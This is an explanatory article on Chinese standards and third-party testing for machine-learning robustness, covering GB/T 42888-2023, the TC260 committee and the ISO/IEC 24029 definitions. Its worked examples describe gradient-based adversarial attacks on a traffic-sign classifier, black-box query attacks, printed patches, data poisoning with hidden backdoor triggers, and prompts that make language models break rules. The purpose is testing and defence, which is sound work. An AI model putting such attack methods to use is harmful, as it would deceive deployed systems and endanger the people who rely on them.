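# Chinese national standards and third-party testing for machine learning robustness

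## Who sets the standards, who tests, and what an adversarial test is

Robustness in machine learning is a system's ability to keep its performance when its inputs or conditions change. The change may be accidental, such as camera noise or fog that was absent from the training images, or someone may alter the input on purpose to cause an error. In China, government committees and industry associations write standards for judging robustness, and state institutes sell tests of it. Nearly all of the standards are voluntary, and the national ones are recent. At the start of 2023, China still had no national security standard for machine learning itself, as opposed to products that use it.

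### The ranks of Chinese standards

The Standardization Law that took effect on 1 January 2018 recognises five ranks of standard, as SESEC explains in *Chinese Standardization*. (SESEC, the Seconded European Standardization Expert in China, is a project that the European Commission and the European standards bodies fund to follow Chinese standardization.) All standards in this system are voluntary except one kind of national standard. Military standards are separate from the system.

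| Standard | Prefix | Issuer | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national | GB | Central government | Compulsory |
| Recommended national | GB/T | Central government | Voluntary |
| Industry | By sector, e.g. YD/T for communications | A ministry | Voluntary |
| Local | DB | Provincial or city authorities | Voluntary |
| Group | T/ and the body's initials | An association or society | Voluntary |
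| Enterprise | Q/ | A company | The company's own |
| National military | GJB | Military equipment authorities | Separate military rules |

Government wrote most Chinese standards until a new law introduced what SESEC, in *Standards and legislation in China*, calls a "dual supply" from government and market. Associations can therefore publish their own group standards on subjects that the national committees have not reached. The law leaves GJB standards to separate rules made by the State Council and the Central Military Commission, and many GJB standards are not public.

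The law puts little pressure on companies to follow a GB/T. Under Article 2, in the translation by the consultancy AppInChina, companies must implement mandatory standards, but the state only encourages them to adopt recommended ones. But a company can become obliged to follow one if a buyer writes the standard's number into a contract or tender, or if the company publicly declares that its product meets the standard, since the law then holds it to that declaration. A regulator can also demand an assessment and use the standard for the method.

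For most models, a duty to test is more likely to come from a contract than from regulation. SESEC's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (2024) matches standards projects to articles of the Interim Administrative Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, China's 2023 regulation on such services. SESEC matched the specification for assessing machine learning algorithms that became GB/T 42888-2023 to Article 17, which requires a security assessment from providers whose services can sway public opinion or mobilise people. It judged supporting standards of this kind "highly likely to become mandatory regulatory requirements". This forecast is narrow because the Measures cover only services that generate content for the public in China, and so exclude, for example, a classifier that looks for scratches on a production line. The only project in SESEC's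 table with the mandatory GB prefix concerns the labelling of AI-generated content, not robustness.

### Two committees and two institutes

TC260, the national committee for information security standards, since renamed the National Cybersecurity Standardization Technical Committee, writes the standards on AI security. General AI standards fall to SC42, a subcommittee of TC28, the national committee for information technology. SC42 has the same number as its international counterpart, the AI subcommittee that the standards organisations ISO and IEC run jointly. Both Chinese committees produce GB/T standards of equal rank, and robustness could fall under either. A model that misreads a road sign in fog has a quality problem, but if it misreads the sign because somebody stuck tape on it, it has a security problem, though the weakness in the model may be much the same.

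Institutes, rather than either committee, do the testing, and two matter most here. CESI, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It houses the secretariats of TC260 and TC28, is listed first among the drafting bodies of TC260's two white papers on AI security, and compiled the *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)*. CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a research institute under the same ministry with roots in telecommunications. One of its experts, Wei Kai, was a lead author of the World Internet Conference's *全球人工智能标准发展报告* (2025), a survey of AI standards worldwide to which Alibaba, Huawei and a Shanghai product-testing company also contributed.

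CESI and CAICT both sell tests and help write standards. The committees' other participants are mostly companies and universities, along with some state laboratories. IBM's Chinese subsidiary and the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, for example, helped draft the 2023 white paper.

### Two white papers and a plan

The first stocktaking was TC260's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019), which 29 companies and institutions compiled and the committee formally released on 27 December of that year, according to SESEC (2020). The drafters found plenty of standards for iris scanners, fingerprint readers, smart homes and personal data, and no official security standard for AI itself. They described four kinds of attack that ordinary cybersecurity did not cover well:

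- adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to mislead a model;
- data poisoning, where the attacker slips bad records into the training data;
- model stealing, by mass querying or by reverse engineering;
- attacks on the software and hardware that run the model.

They also drew up a six-part plan, with one part for testing and evaluation, and put algorithm robustness first among the priority subjects for testing standards.

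In 2019, China still lacked a national standard in this area. A group standard, T/CESA 1026-2018, already set out indicators and a process for assessing deep learning algorithms, and the white paper's drafters knew of international work on assessing the robustness of neural networks. The 2021 consultation draft of a national standard, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, combined security guidance for developers with procedures for assessing how susceptible an algorithm is to attack.

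That text was awaiting final approval as the country's first national standard on AI security in May 2023, when the committee's working group published the second white paper, TC260's *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）* (2023). The annex lists only four items under AI security proper, and the only one already in force was a group standard on risk management. It lists another 29 as directly related to AI, of which about three quarters deal with biometric recognition, especially face recognition. The working group also acknowledged that definitions of properties such as reliability still differed between documents, and it asked for common definitions and measures.

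Six months after ChatGPT's release, the drafters' attention had shifted to other subjects. The standards they wanted out quickly to support new regulations dealt with generative AI's training data, the human labelling of that data, synthetic media and automated decisions. In the paper, the drafters still named unreliability under interference or attack as the main obstacle to self-driving cars and fully automatic surgery, and still asked for guidance against adversarial examples. But political demand for standards now centred on chatbots, and a standard for testing an image classifier had to compete for the committee's time.

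TC260's present plan is the draft AI Security Standards System, version 1.0, on which it consulted from 26 January to 21 February 2025 (Digital Policy Alert). The draft is based on the committee's AI Security Governance Framework of September 2024, and an annex matches each standard to the risks in that framework. The framework lists three kinds of risk within the technology (models and algorithms, data, and systems) and four that arise in use (network, physical, cognitive and ethical). According to SESEC (2025), TC260 had by then issued 12 recommended national standards on AI security, one technical document and three implementation guidelines. It was working on one mandatory standard, six more recommended ones and another guideline.

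Testing has not always had its own category in these plans. It was one of the six parts in 2019. The version SESEC described in December 2024 had 43 current and planned projects and five groups, none of them for testing. The consultation draft released a few weeks later included a category for testing and evaluation standards, judging by the summary in MLex's *China releases draft AI security-standards framework for public consultation* (2025). GMT8 Press reported that version 2.0 of the underlying framework came out on 15 September 2025, so the plan may need another revision.

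TC260 also publishes guidance that goes beyond testable requirements. On 19 May 2026 it published a guideline on ethics and safety in AI applications. SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026) lists testing institutions among the guideline's intended readers. However, the guideline sets out principles on subjects from personal information to intellectual property, and a laboratory cannot compute a robustness score from them.

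### What "third-party" and the accreditation marks attest

A first-party test is done by the model's developer, and a second-party test by a customer before buying the model. A third-party test is done by someone independent of both, which ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary of conformity assessment, defines as being independent of the object's supplier and having no interest in using the object.

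A third-party tester must be independent of the product, but not of the standard. CESI can draft a standard, charge a company for testing a classifier against it, and still count as a third party. This arrangement has some merit because the people who drafted a standard know what its clauses mean. However, they also want their standard to succeed, and third-party status does not exclude that interest. An institute is not a third party if it helped build the model or intends to use it.

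Chinese test reports often carry a CNAS mark, a CMA mark, or both. CNAS, the China National Accreditation Service for Conformity Assessment, accredits laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for laboratory competence. Its assessors examine staff, equipment and records, and check that the laboratory validates its methods and protects its results from commercial pressure. This accreditation is voluntary. CMA is closer to a licence, which market regulators grant. A laboratory needs it to issue data that must serve as proof, for instance before a court or a government department.

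Both marks apply only to the tests on a published list. A laboratory may hold CNAS accreditation for measuring battery life but not for attacking neural networks, so the logo on a report means little until someone checks that the list includes the standard the report cites. The marks show that the laboratory can carry out the procedure properly, but not that the model is robust, because the procedure itself may use a weak attack.

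### One image classifier under attack

Suppose a model classifies photographs of traffic signs. Each photograph is 224 by 224 pixels, and each pixel has three colour values from 0 to 255, so the model receives a list of 150,528 numbers, x. It returns a score for every type of sign, and its answer is the type with the highest score. Suppose one photograph shows a stop sign and the model identifies it correctly.

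An adversarial example is a second list, x′, close to the first, for which the model gives a wrong answer. In 2019, TC260 described the method as adding subtle interference, which a person would typically not recognise, so that the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Its white paper described an experiment in which researchers slightly modified a real stop sign and a detection system classified it as a speed limit sign. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, cites the same kind of failure, as well as a recognition system that misidentified people because of the glasses they wore.

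"Close" needs a number, and that number is the perturbation budget, usually written ε. In its commonest form it caps the change to every single value. With a budget of 8, the tester may raise or lower each of the 150,528 numbers by at most 8 steps out of 255, about 3 per cent of the range. The test then asks whether some x′ exists such that

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8 for every i, and the model's answer for x′ is not "stop sign".

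Other budgets cap the total change or the number of pixels that may change. A model that withstands every change within a budget of 8 per value may still misread a real sign with a strip of tape on it, because the tape drastically alters a small patch of the picture and leaves the rest unchanged.

Changes this small would hardly affect the model's output if they were random, but an attacker can choose them so that their effects add up. Let L be the model's error, which training tries to minimize. For small changes, L rises by roughly the sum of gᵢδᵢ, where δᵢ is the change to value i and gᵢ is the gradient, or how steeply L responds to that value. Random noise makes some terms positive and others negative, so most of the effect cancels. An attacker matches the sign of each δᵢ to the sign of gᵢ, so every term increases the error. If all the gᵢ were equal in size, the attacker's change would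 raise L by about 388 times as much as typical random noise of the same amplitude, because 388 is roughly the square root of 150,528, the number of values. The actual ratio differs because real gradients are uneven and real models are not linear. Even so, a good result on noisy pictures is weak evidence that a model can resist attacks, so a standard needs separate tests for the two.

The tester needs the gradient to choose the signs. In a white-box test, the tester has the model's structure and parameters and can calculate the gradient exactly. In a black-box test, the tester can only submit pictures and see the output. If the output includes scores, the tester can estimate the gradient by raising and lowering each value slightly and comparing the scores. Doing this for all 150,528 values takes more than 300,000 queries per estimate for one photograph, so practical methods use sampling that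 needs fewer queries. If the model returns only a label, the tester can start from a picture the model already gets wrong and move it step by step towards the original while keeping the answer wrong. The tester can also build a substitute model, run a white-box attack on it, and try the resulting pictures on the real model. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses.

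The division between white-box and black-box attacks is also standard outside China. Vassilev and colleagues treat the two separately, and *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI*, from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, has a section on techniques that require no knowledge of the model. A white-box test requires the developer to give the laboratory its model files, which some developers refuse to do. A black-box test needs only access to an interface. The laboratory then repeats the attack on a set of pictures, and the attack success rate is the share on which the model fails.

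## What the standards mean by robustness

An attack success rate measures robustness only under some definitions of the term. In the same contract, a buyer can use "robustness" to mean that a camera works in fog, while a laboratory uses it to mean that the camera works when someone deliberately alters pixels.

### The vocabulary standards

GB/T 41867-2022 is China's national standard for artificial intelligence terminology. It was issued on 12 October 2022 and took effect on 1 May 2023, according to *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果*, a glossary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (2024). Clause 3.4.4 defines reliability and clause 3.4.9 defines robustness, but as a vocabulary the standard does not prescribe a test or a pass mark for either.

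Other standards borrow these entries, and an assessor has to check whether the wording has changed. *Technical requirements for reliability of complex intelligent systems* (Chinese Institute of Command and Control, 2025) cites both clauses but marks its versions as modified, without listing the changes. Its definition of robustness, drafted by a group that includes defence-industry institutes, covers perturbation, noise and shifts in the data. This is not the national definition, so a test plan that relies on clause 3.4.9 should copy the clause from GB/T 41867 itself. The document also defines adversarial robustness separately and gives no source for that entry, which weakly suggests that the national vocabulary does not define the term.

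The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). It groups the terms related to trustworthiness under clause 3.5, so its clause numbers do not match those in the Chinese standard. A separate series, ISO/IEC 24029, covers neural networks. Its first part, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), defines robustness as the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". The draft of the third part, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), uses the same wording and takes its terms from ISO/IEC 22989.

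The word "performance" is also ambiguous. Software engineers usually mean speed by it, while machine learning researchers mean how well a model does its task. According to arc42, a documentation project for software architects, ISO/IEC 25059, the quality model for AI systems, avoids this confusion by using the term "functional correctness" instead. A model that gives the right answer in fog but takes twice as long is still robust by that definition. In a car's braking system, the delay may matter as much as the answer, and the buyer would have to ask for a separate test of speed.

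Reliability is the term most easily confused with robustness. Electropedia's *reliability* (2020), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", a definition taken from an information security standard. A classifier that correctly labels clear photographs every day for a year is reliable in this sense, even if nobody has tested it on photographs taken in fog.

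The relationship between robustness and reliability is not settled. ISO/IEC 25059 makes robustness one component of reliability. According to the Tsinghua glossary, which draws on GB/T 41867 and an ethics guide, a reliable system should have some ability to resist malicious attack and a fallback for serious problems, so an attack test could count as a reliability test. *Artificial Intelligence Resilience* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides resilience into robustness, defence, recovery and evolution, which seems to put resistance to attack outside robustness. It also uses 稳健性 (*wenjianxing*) for robustness, whereas the Chinese Institute of Command and Control uses 鲁棒性 (*lubangxing*), which imitates the sound of the English word. A search of Chinese standards or tenders needs to include both terms.

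### Three readings of one word

The differences are easier to see as formulas. For the traffic-sign model, let t be a change in conditions, and let A(t) be the share of test photographs the model reads correctly after that change. A₀ is the share it reads correctly with no change, and τ is the loss of accuracy the user will accept.

Under the any-conditions reading, the model must satisfy

A(t) ≥ A₀ − τ for every t in T, where T has no limit.

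Under the natural-change reading, it must satisfy

average of A(t) over all t in N ≥ A₀ − τ,

where N is a set of noises, weather conditions or other shifts in the data, weighted by how often each occurs. Under the attack reading, it must satisfy

R(ε) ≥ A₀ − τ,

where R(ε) is the share of photographs x that the model reads correctly for every alteration δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε. This is the perturbation budget of the stop-sign example, and another budget would replace the condition on δ.

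No model can pass a literal any-conditions test, because those conditions include an unplugged camera. Nor could anyone test a model on every input. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), the second part of the series, puts the number of possible colour images with n pixels at up to 256 to the power 3n. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that number has more than 362,000 digits. The 2021 overview mainly discusses changes in input data, but deliberately keeps the wide wording so as not to exclude hardware failure. On the next page, it narrows robustness to how a system performs with atypical data, as opposed to the data expected in normal operation.

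Robustness to natural changes and robustness to attack can receive different scores even when both tests permit exactly the same changes. Suppose a model classifies 100 photographs correctly. Brightening them makes it fail on 10, darkening them on a different 10, and blurring them on another 10. If the three changes are equally common, the average accuracy is 90 per cent. An attacker can choose whichever change works on each photograph, so the model fails on 30 and its accuracy under attack is 70 per cent.

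| Document | Reading it supports | What limits the changes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) | Any conditions in the definition, atypical data in the methods | Goals that the organisation sets |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) | Natural or adversarial change | A domain with bounded attributes |
| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (draft, 2025) | Any conditions in the definition, natural change and attack in the methods | A described domain and, for attacks, a fixed maximum |
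| ISO/IEC 25059, as arc42 quotes it | Any conditions, for functional correctness | No limit in the definition |

GB/T 41867 supplies the Chinese term, but clause 3.4.9 does not specify which attack a laboratory should run or at what budget. The sets T and N and the number ε have to come from a test standard or the test plan.

The 2023 part of the ISO/IEC series introduces the idea of a domain, the set of inputs that a network is meant to handle, described by attributes with limits. For a face recognition system, one attribute might be face size, with a minimum of 40 by 40 pixels. Within a domain, the tester can ask about stability, the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. The question can be closed (does the answer hold for every rotation up to 5 degrees?) or open (what is the largest rotation that leaves the answer unchanged?). This part uses mathematical proof,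 and an attempt may produce a proof, a counterexample or no conclusive result. A proof usually covers only inputs close to one photograph, so proving that a model still recognises one car at every angle within 5 degrees does not guarantee that it will do the same for another car.

ISO/IEC's 2025 draft divides robustness by domain. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within the intended use, such as a bad microphone for a system meant to transcribe German as spoken in Germany. Out-of-domain robustness concerns conditions outside the intended use, such as Austrian German. Testing the system on Austrian speakers shows users how it performs on that speech, but does not imply that it was designed for it. The draft classifies adversarial robustness as in-domain, presumably because a slightly altered input, such as a modified stop sign, is still one the system is meant to handle.

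The draft does not separate in-domain from out-of-domain robustness consistently. It discusses shifts in data distribution under the in-domain heading, but defines out-of-domain robustness to include data with a different distribution. It also gives adversarial testing as an example of a method whose pass rule compares in-domain with out-of-domain results. Two laboratories could therefore classify the same attack differently and judge it by different rules. The text dates from 8 December 2025 and was open to comment, so the final standard may differ.

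### Anquan: safety and security in one word

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both safety, meaning protection from accidental harm, and security, meaning protection from deliberate harm. Writers who want only one meaning add a qualifier, as in 功能安全 (functional safety) and 网络安全 (cybersecurity). Both meanings often appear in the same document. *复杂智能系统功能安全性技术要求*, published by the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (2025), is a functional safety standard, but its list of required references opens with three cybersecurity standards, on generative AI services, data labelling and AI computing platforms.

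An "anquan assessment" (安全评估) therefore has no fixed scope. For a car maker, it may mean an analysis of what happens when the camera fails. A bank may expect the assessor to look for ways to break into the server. For a public chatbot, it may mean the assessment under Article 17 of the 2023 Measures on generative AI. None of these necessarily includes an attack on the model's inputs. ISO/IEC's 2021 overview lists robustness, reliability, safety and security as separate desirable properties, and an assessor could examine safety and security at length without measuring robustness.

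Passing a robustness test does not establish safety. A car's classifier may read stop signs correctly in all weather while the car takes too long to brake. A contract that asks only for an anquan assessment lets the laboratory decide which of these problems to examine. The buyer should therefore name the property in Chinese, such as 对抗鲁棒性 for adversarial robustness, and attach the set of input changes the laboratory should test.

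### Fog, a patch, poisoned data and a prompt

Fog on a camera fits the natural-change reading of robustness. ISO/IEC's 2023 text gives weather as an example of expected variation for a self-driving car's network. Whether fog is in-domain depends on the operating conditions the developer declared. If the developer restricted the system to clear daylight, fog is outside the domain, and a poor result in fog is a warning to users rather than a breach of the specification.

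An attack test with a small budget provides little evidence of how a model will handle fog, because fog changes pixels by far more. In a simple simulation of fog, each pixel becomes a mixture of 70 per cent scene and 30 per cent pale grey. A dark pixel with value 40, mixed with grey of value 230, becomes 97. That is a change of 57 steps, about seven times the budget of 8 in the stop-sign example. But fog is not chosen to fool the model, so a model may handle fog and still fail against a well-chosen change of 8.

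The 2025 text also allows a system's robustness to come from an organisational measure, such as handing control to an operator. If a car did this in fog, the tester would measure how dependably the system detects fog, and the classifier's accuracy in fog would matter less. This is a reasonable way to build a car, but the two results are not interchangeable, and readers can't tell which one the laboratory obtained if the report gives only the word "robust".

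A printed patch belongs to the attack reading, with a different budget. The attacker may give the pixels inside a region any value but must leave the rest alone:

δᵢ = 0 for every i outside the patch, with no limit on δᵢ inside it except the range of valid pixel values.

A patch of 40 by 40 pixels covers about 3 per cent of the photograph. It has to work after printing, from several distances and in changing light, which a purely digital test leaves out. The 2025 draft describes adversarial examples as inputs with slight perturbations. A patch drastically changes the colours in a small area, so it is unclear from this wording whether a laboratory has to test one, and the test plan has to include patches by name.

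Poisoned training data fits none of the three formulas, because they all hold the model fixed and change what it sees. Poisoning changes the model. A suitable formula would compare the model f with every model f′ that the same training process could produce after an attacker has altered up to k records:

accuracy of f′ ≥ accuracy of f − τ.

This condition is still incomplete. The attacker may have planted a backdoor, which leaves the model accurate on ordinary photographs and makes it fail only when a chosen mark appears. A laboratory that receives only the finished model has no clean version to compare it with, so it would have to ask where the training data came from or search for the mark. A test that only alters inputs was not designed to find poisoning, even if "any circumstances" can be stretched to include it.

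Vassilev and colleagues note that people often use "robustness" for the ability to withstand attacks on security and privacy in general, including poisoning. They exclude failures that occur without an attacker, such as plain inaccuracy, which would include errors caused by ordinary fog. By contrast, judging by its methods, ISO/IEC's 2021 overview clearly covers fog, while poisoning is a marginal case.

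The definition of robustness is hardest to apply to a prompt that makes a language model break its rules. A sign has a correct label, but the acceptable response to a request for forbidden instructions depends on rules that somebody must first write. If "performance" means completing the user's request, a model that complies fluently has performed well. The tester can count this as a failure only if performance is defined to include following the rules.

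The budget also stops making sense, since the attacker can write a new prompt of any length instead of slightly altering an innocent one. The 2025 draft's language examples test only small changes, namely swapped letters or a random web address added to the end of a social media post. A model could give stable answers under all of these changes and still produce a prohibited answer in response to a persuasive story. Vassilev and colleagues classify prompt attacks separately in their taxonomy for generative AI, which includes a category for misuse that has no equivalent among the attacks on predictive models. A laboratory can test for the problem by fixing a set of prompts, or an attacker's method and number of attempts, and counting violations. Calling the result "adversarial robustness" is defensible, but it isn't comparable with an image classifier's score.

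### What a definition leaves to the tester

All four cases leave open which changes to allow, how large they may be, and how much loss to accept. ISO/IEC's 2021 workflow begins with these choices. An organisation states its goals and selects metrics before it plans a test, and its stakeholders may have to approve them. The 2025 draft is stricter, requiring a threshold based on the task and context before the assessment begins, with written reasons for choosing it. Without that rule, a laboratory could look at the result first and then choose a threshold that the model meets.

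No standard in the ISO/IEC series sets a universal threshold for robustness. Vassilev and colleagues also decline to recommend a tolerable level of risk, because it depends on the application. This is sensible, since a mistake in sorting holiday photographs does less harm than one in driving through a junction. But without a shared threshold, a developer and a buyer can follow the same definition and still disagree about whether the model passed.

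The word "maintain" causes a problem because a model can maintain poor performance. Under the draft's rule for drops in performance, a model is robust if the drop is smaller than the threshold. With a threshold of 5 percentage points, a model whose accuracy falls from 98 per cent in clear weather to 92 per cent in fog fails, while one that falls from 60 to 58 per cent passes. Yet the failing model is much more accurate in fog. A buyer who cares about accuracy on the road should therefore set a minimum accuracy as well as a maximum drop.

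A usable requirement for the traffic-sign model might be that accuracy stays above 90 per cent, and falls by less than 5 percentage points, when simulated fog mixes up to 30 per cent grey into the image. The requirement might also be that accuracy stays above 70 per cent when an attacker who has the model's parameters changes each pixel value by at most 8. The buyer can dispute the 70 per cent threshold or ask why the requirement does not mention adversarial patches.

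## Assessing an algorithm under the TC260 standard

A buyer who requires, for example, 70 per cent accuracy when an attacker may change each pixel value by 8 needs a procedure for checking it. TC260's procedure is GB/T 42888-2023, *Information security technology—Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms* (2023). The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China issued it on 6 August 2023, and it took effect on 1 March 2024. The standard covers the security of machine learning algorithms as a whole, so resistance to altered inputs is only one part of an assessment.

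Two companies sell English translations of the standard, for 465 and 649 US dollars. Both provide the scope, definitions and table of contents for free, but not the requirements or assessment methods. The free pages show how an assessment is organised, but not whether the standard specifies a metric, an attack, a perturbation budget or a pass mark for robustness. Anyone citing the standard in a contract should check those four points in the full Chinese text first.

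### From the 2021 draft to the final text

TC260 completed its consultation draft on 27 July 2021 and took comments from 4 August to 2 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Security specifications and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms*. The final standard followed two years of revision, and even the changes visible from outside are large, so foreign readers may be misled if they rely on CSET's free English translation of the draft instead.

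| | Draft, July 2021 | Final, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Security specification and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms | Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms |
| Drafting bodies | 18 | 34 |
| Main subjects | Security risks, protective measures in design and development, assessment | Requirements and assessment methods for technology and for services, assessment process |
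| Recommendation services | No mention in CSET's or Digital Policy Alert's summary | Two annexes, about 15 pages |

The new title probably matters little, since the final text still contains security requirements as well as assessment methods. The material on recommendation services is a bigger change. The standard defines a recommendation service using the same five categories of algorithm as China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on 1 March 2022, five months after the consultation closed. TC260 therefore probably wrote, or at least rewrote, the annexes after the consultation.

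The drafting group also changed. Of the 18 original bodies, only Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications is missing from the final list in SAMR's text, if Alibaba's two subsidiaries count as one. Another 17 joined, including the Fifteenth Research Institute of CETC, a defence electronics group, and the companies behind the ride-hailing service Didi and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. Didi and Zhihu had a direct interest in the annexes because they use algorithms to assign drivers and rank posts, respectively.

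The 2023 edition may have kept a robustness requirement from the draft unchanged, moved it to another clause or dropped it, and the only way to find out is to compare the two full texts. The draft is still useful to a developer preparing for an assessment, because it contains TC260's early procedures for judging how susceptible an algorithm is to attack. But a laboratory has to take its clause numbers from the 2023 edition, and a threshold that appears only in the draft has no authority.

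### What the standard covers

Clause 4 sets out the security principles and the levels of security requirement. One of the two sellers translates the Chinese term as "levels" and the other as "classification". If the Chinese text does grade the requirements, a model could meet the lower level and fail the higher one, so a report should name the level as well as the standard's number.

Clause 5 covers algorithm technology and clause 6 covers services. Each gives security requirements and then the methods for assessing them. The division follows the definition of a provider in clause 3, which includes companies that develop and supply an algorithm and companies that use one to provide a service.

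If one company trains the traffic-sign model and a car maker uses it in a driver-assistance service, clause 5 applies to the developer and clause 6 to the car maker. According to a note in the standard, services mostly fall in the deployment and running stage of an algorithm's life, so the car maker may have no training records or access to the model's parameters. If the car maker wants a white-box test, the purchase contract should therefore require the developer to hand over the model files.

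The five categories of algorithm are those that generate content, push personalised items, rank and select, search and filter, and make dispatch decisions. Annexes A and B contain the requirements and assessment methods for recommendation services. Both annexes are normative, a term that does not refer to legal force but means that a provider has to follow them to claim that a recommendation service meets the standard.

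A recommendation service would also need a different perturbation budget from the one for images. Someone who wants to push a product up a shop's ranking may create fake accounts and have them click on it. A sensible budget would limit the number of fake accounts or clicks, and the tester would measure how far the product rises. The traffic-sign test doesn't measure resistance to this kind of manipulation.

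Judging by the table of contents, the annexes fill about half of the document, the requirements for algorithm technology take up about three pages, and their assessment methods take up about four. Those seven pages have to cover security from an algorithm's design to its retirement, which leaves little room for detailed attack instructions for each type of model. They could still include a pass mark, since that needs only one line.

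A Chinese standard can make another document's test method part of its own requirements by citing that document as a normative reference. Clause 2 of GB/T 42888 lists no normative references, so the standard must itself describe any attack it prescribes.

The free pages of the standard define machine learning algorithm, algorithm provider, recommendation service and algorithm lifecycle, but not robustness or adversarial example. The standard has no normative references, so it does not adopt the definition of robustness in GB/T 41867, the national AI vocabulary. The assessor should therefore write the chosen definition of robustness into the assessment plan, even if both sides think they agree on it.

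### Who builds the test set

A later TC260 document refers readers to clause 5.1.3 a) of the standard for how to construct a test data set. Clause 5.1 contains the requirements and clause 5.2 the assessment methods, so the provider appears to be responsible for building the test set and the assessor for checking it afterwards.

This gives the provider considerable influence over the result. Suppose the traffic-sign model classifies 98 per cent of clear photographs correctly and 60 per cent of foggy ones. It would score about 96 per cent on a test set of 950 clear and 50 foggy photographs, but 79 per cent on a set with 500 of each. The provider may have chosen the first set honestly, since 5 per cent fog may be realistic for the roads where the car will drive.

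An assessor should ask for a separate score for each condition and check how many photographs were used to calculate it. With 50 foggy photographs, a score of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The assessor can also add photographs that the provider has never seen, to guard against a model tuned to the provider's own test set.

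The rest of the evidence comes from different parties. Whatever the exact wording of clause 5, an assessor of the traffic-sign model would need roughly the following.

| Question | Evidence | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model work in noise and fog? | Labelled photographs with recorded conditions, and the model's answers | Developer, with additions from the assessor |
| Does it resist altered inputs? | Model files for a white-box test, or an interface for a black-box test | Developer |
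| Could someone have poisoned it? | Records of data sources, labelling and training runs | Developer and data suppliers |
| Would anyone notice an attack in use? | Input logs, alerts and incident records | Car maker |

Documents can partly answer the last two questions, but not the first two. A developer may have a written policy on adversarial examples even if its model fails on every one. If an assessment consists only of interviews and document review, its report shouldn't describe it as a robustness test.

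### From preparation to report

Clause 7 describes the assessment process in less than three pages, covering preparation, an assessment scheme, implementation, results and a report. The people involved therefore have to make many decisions themselves.

For the traffic-sign model, preparation would begin with identifying the exact version under assessment, because developers update models often and two versions with the same product name can react differently to the same attack. The assessor can record a hash of the model file, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if the file changes. The parties also have to agree on the conditions in which the model is meant to work, and on which of clause 5, clause 6 and the annexes apply.

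The scheme is the most important document for robustness because the assessor can use it to settle what a definition leaves open. It should state the attack, the budget, the number of attempts and the minimum accuracy before testing begins. GB/T 45225-2025, a later national standard on assessing deep learning algorithms, is one place to look for test methods.

During implementation, the assessor should first measure accuracy on unaltered photographs, then run the tests for natural changes and for attacks. The records need to be detailed enough for someone else to repeat every test, including attacks that failed. If an attack never succeeds, the model may be robust, or the tester may have made a mistake in the code.

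A developer who learns of a failure partway through an assessment will often want to fix the model and continue. The assessor should then also repeat the earlier tests on the new version. Training a model on altered pictures commonly makes it more resistant to attack but less accurate on ordinary photographs, so the assessor can't reuse the old accuracy figure in the new report.

The conclusion should give a result for each requirement. For example, a model might score 93 per cent in fog, where the minimum is 90, and 64 per cent under attack, where the minimum is 70. A buyer could base a decision on those two results, but not on a single verdict of "basically compliant". The report should also list what the assessor did not test, such as printed patches.

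An assessment under GB/T 42888 does not have to involve a third party. The scope describes the standard as guidance for providers in securing and assessing their algorithms, so a developer can apply it to its own model. A buyer who sees the standard cited in a brochure would need to ask who carried out the assessment.

### A reference for regulators

ChineseStandard.net, which sells GB/T 42888, lists it as a recommended standard, and the scope section adds only that it can serve as a reference for regulatory assessments. This wording lets regulators use the method but does not require them to, nor does it require companies to obtain a report. According to SESEC, several TC260 projects are meant to turn the 2023 Measures on generative AI into requirements companies can act on, which gives providers of public chatbots a reason to take the committee's standards seriously.

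The operator of a news app that ranks articles has more reason to follow GB/T 42888 than the maker of a traffic-sign classifier. The rules on recommendation algorithms apply directly to the app, and the standard's annexes address its type of service. The classifier generates no content for the public and recommends nothing, so the rules on generative AI and recommendation algorithms do not apply to it. Any duty for its maker to follow the standard would most likely come from a contract.

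TC260 does not appear to have revised the standard. Code of China, the other seller, still listed it as valid in December 2025, with no successor, and a TC260 draft of January 2026 cites the 2023 edition. Contracts should still cite the year. Under the usual Chinese drafting rule, a reference without a date means the latest edition, so a future revision could change the test during a long contract.

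### Content control in GB/T 45654-2025

TC260 had meanwhile turned to chatbots. SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), GB/T 45654-2025, came out on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. It is also a recommended standard, but it is more closely connected to regulation. According to its introduction, it mainly concerns services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports their filing and registration.

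The standard is precise about content but vague about attacks. The figures below come from the requirements and a reference annex on assessment methods in SAMR's text.

| Subject | What the provider must achieve | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | Reject a source with too much illegal or unhealthy information | Over 5 per cent |
| Filtered training data, manual check | Acceptable share in a sample of at least 4,000 items | At least 96 per cent |
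| Filtered training data, automated check | Acceptable share in at least 10 per cent of the data | At least 98 per cent |
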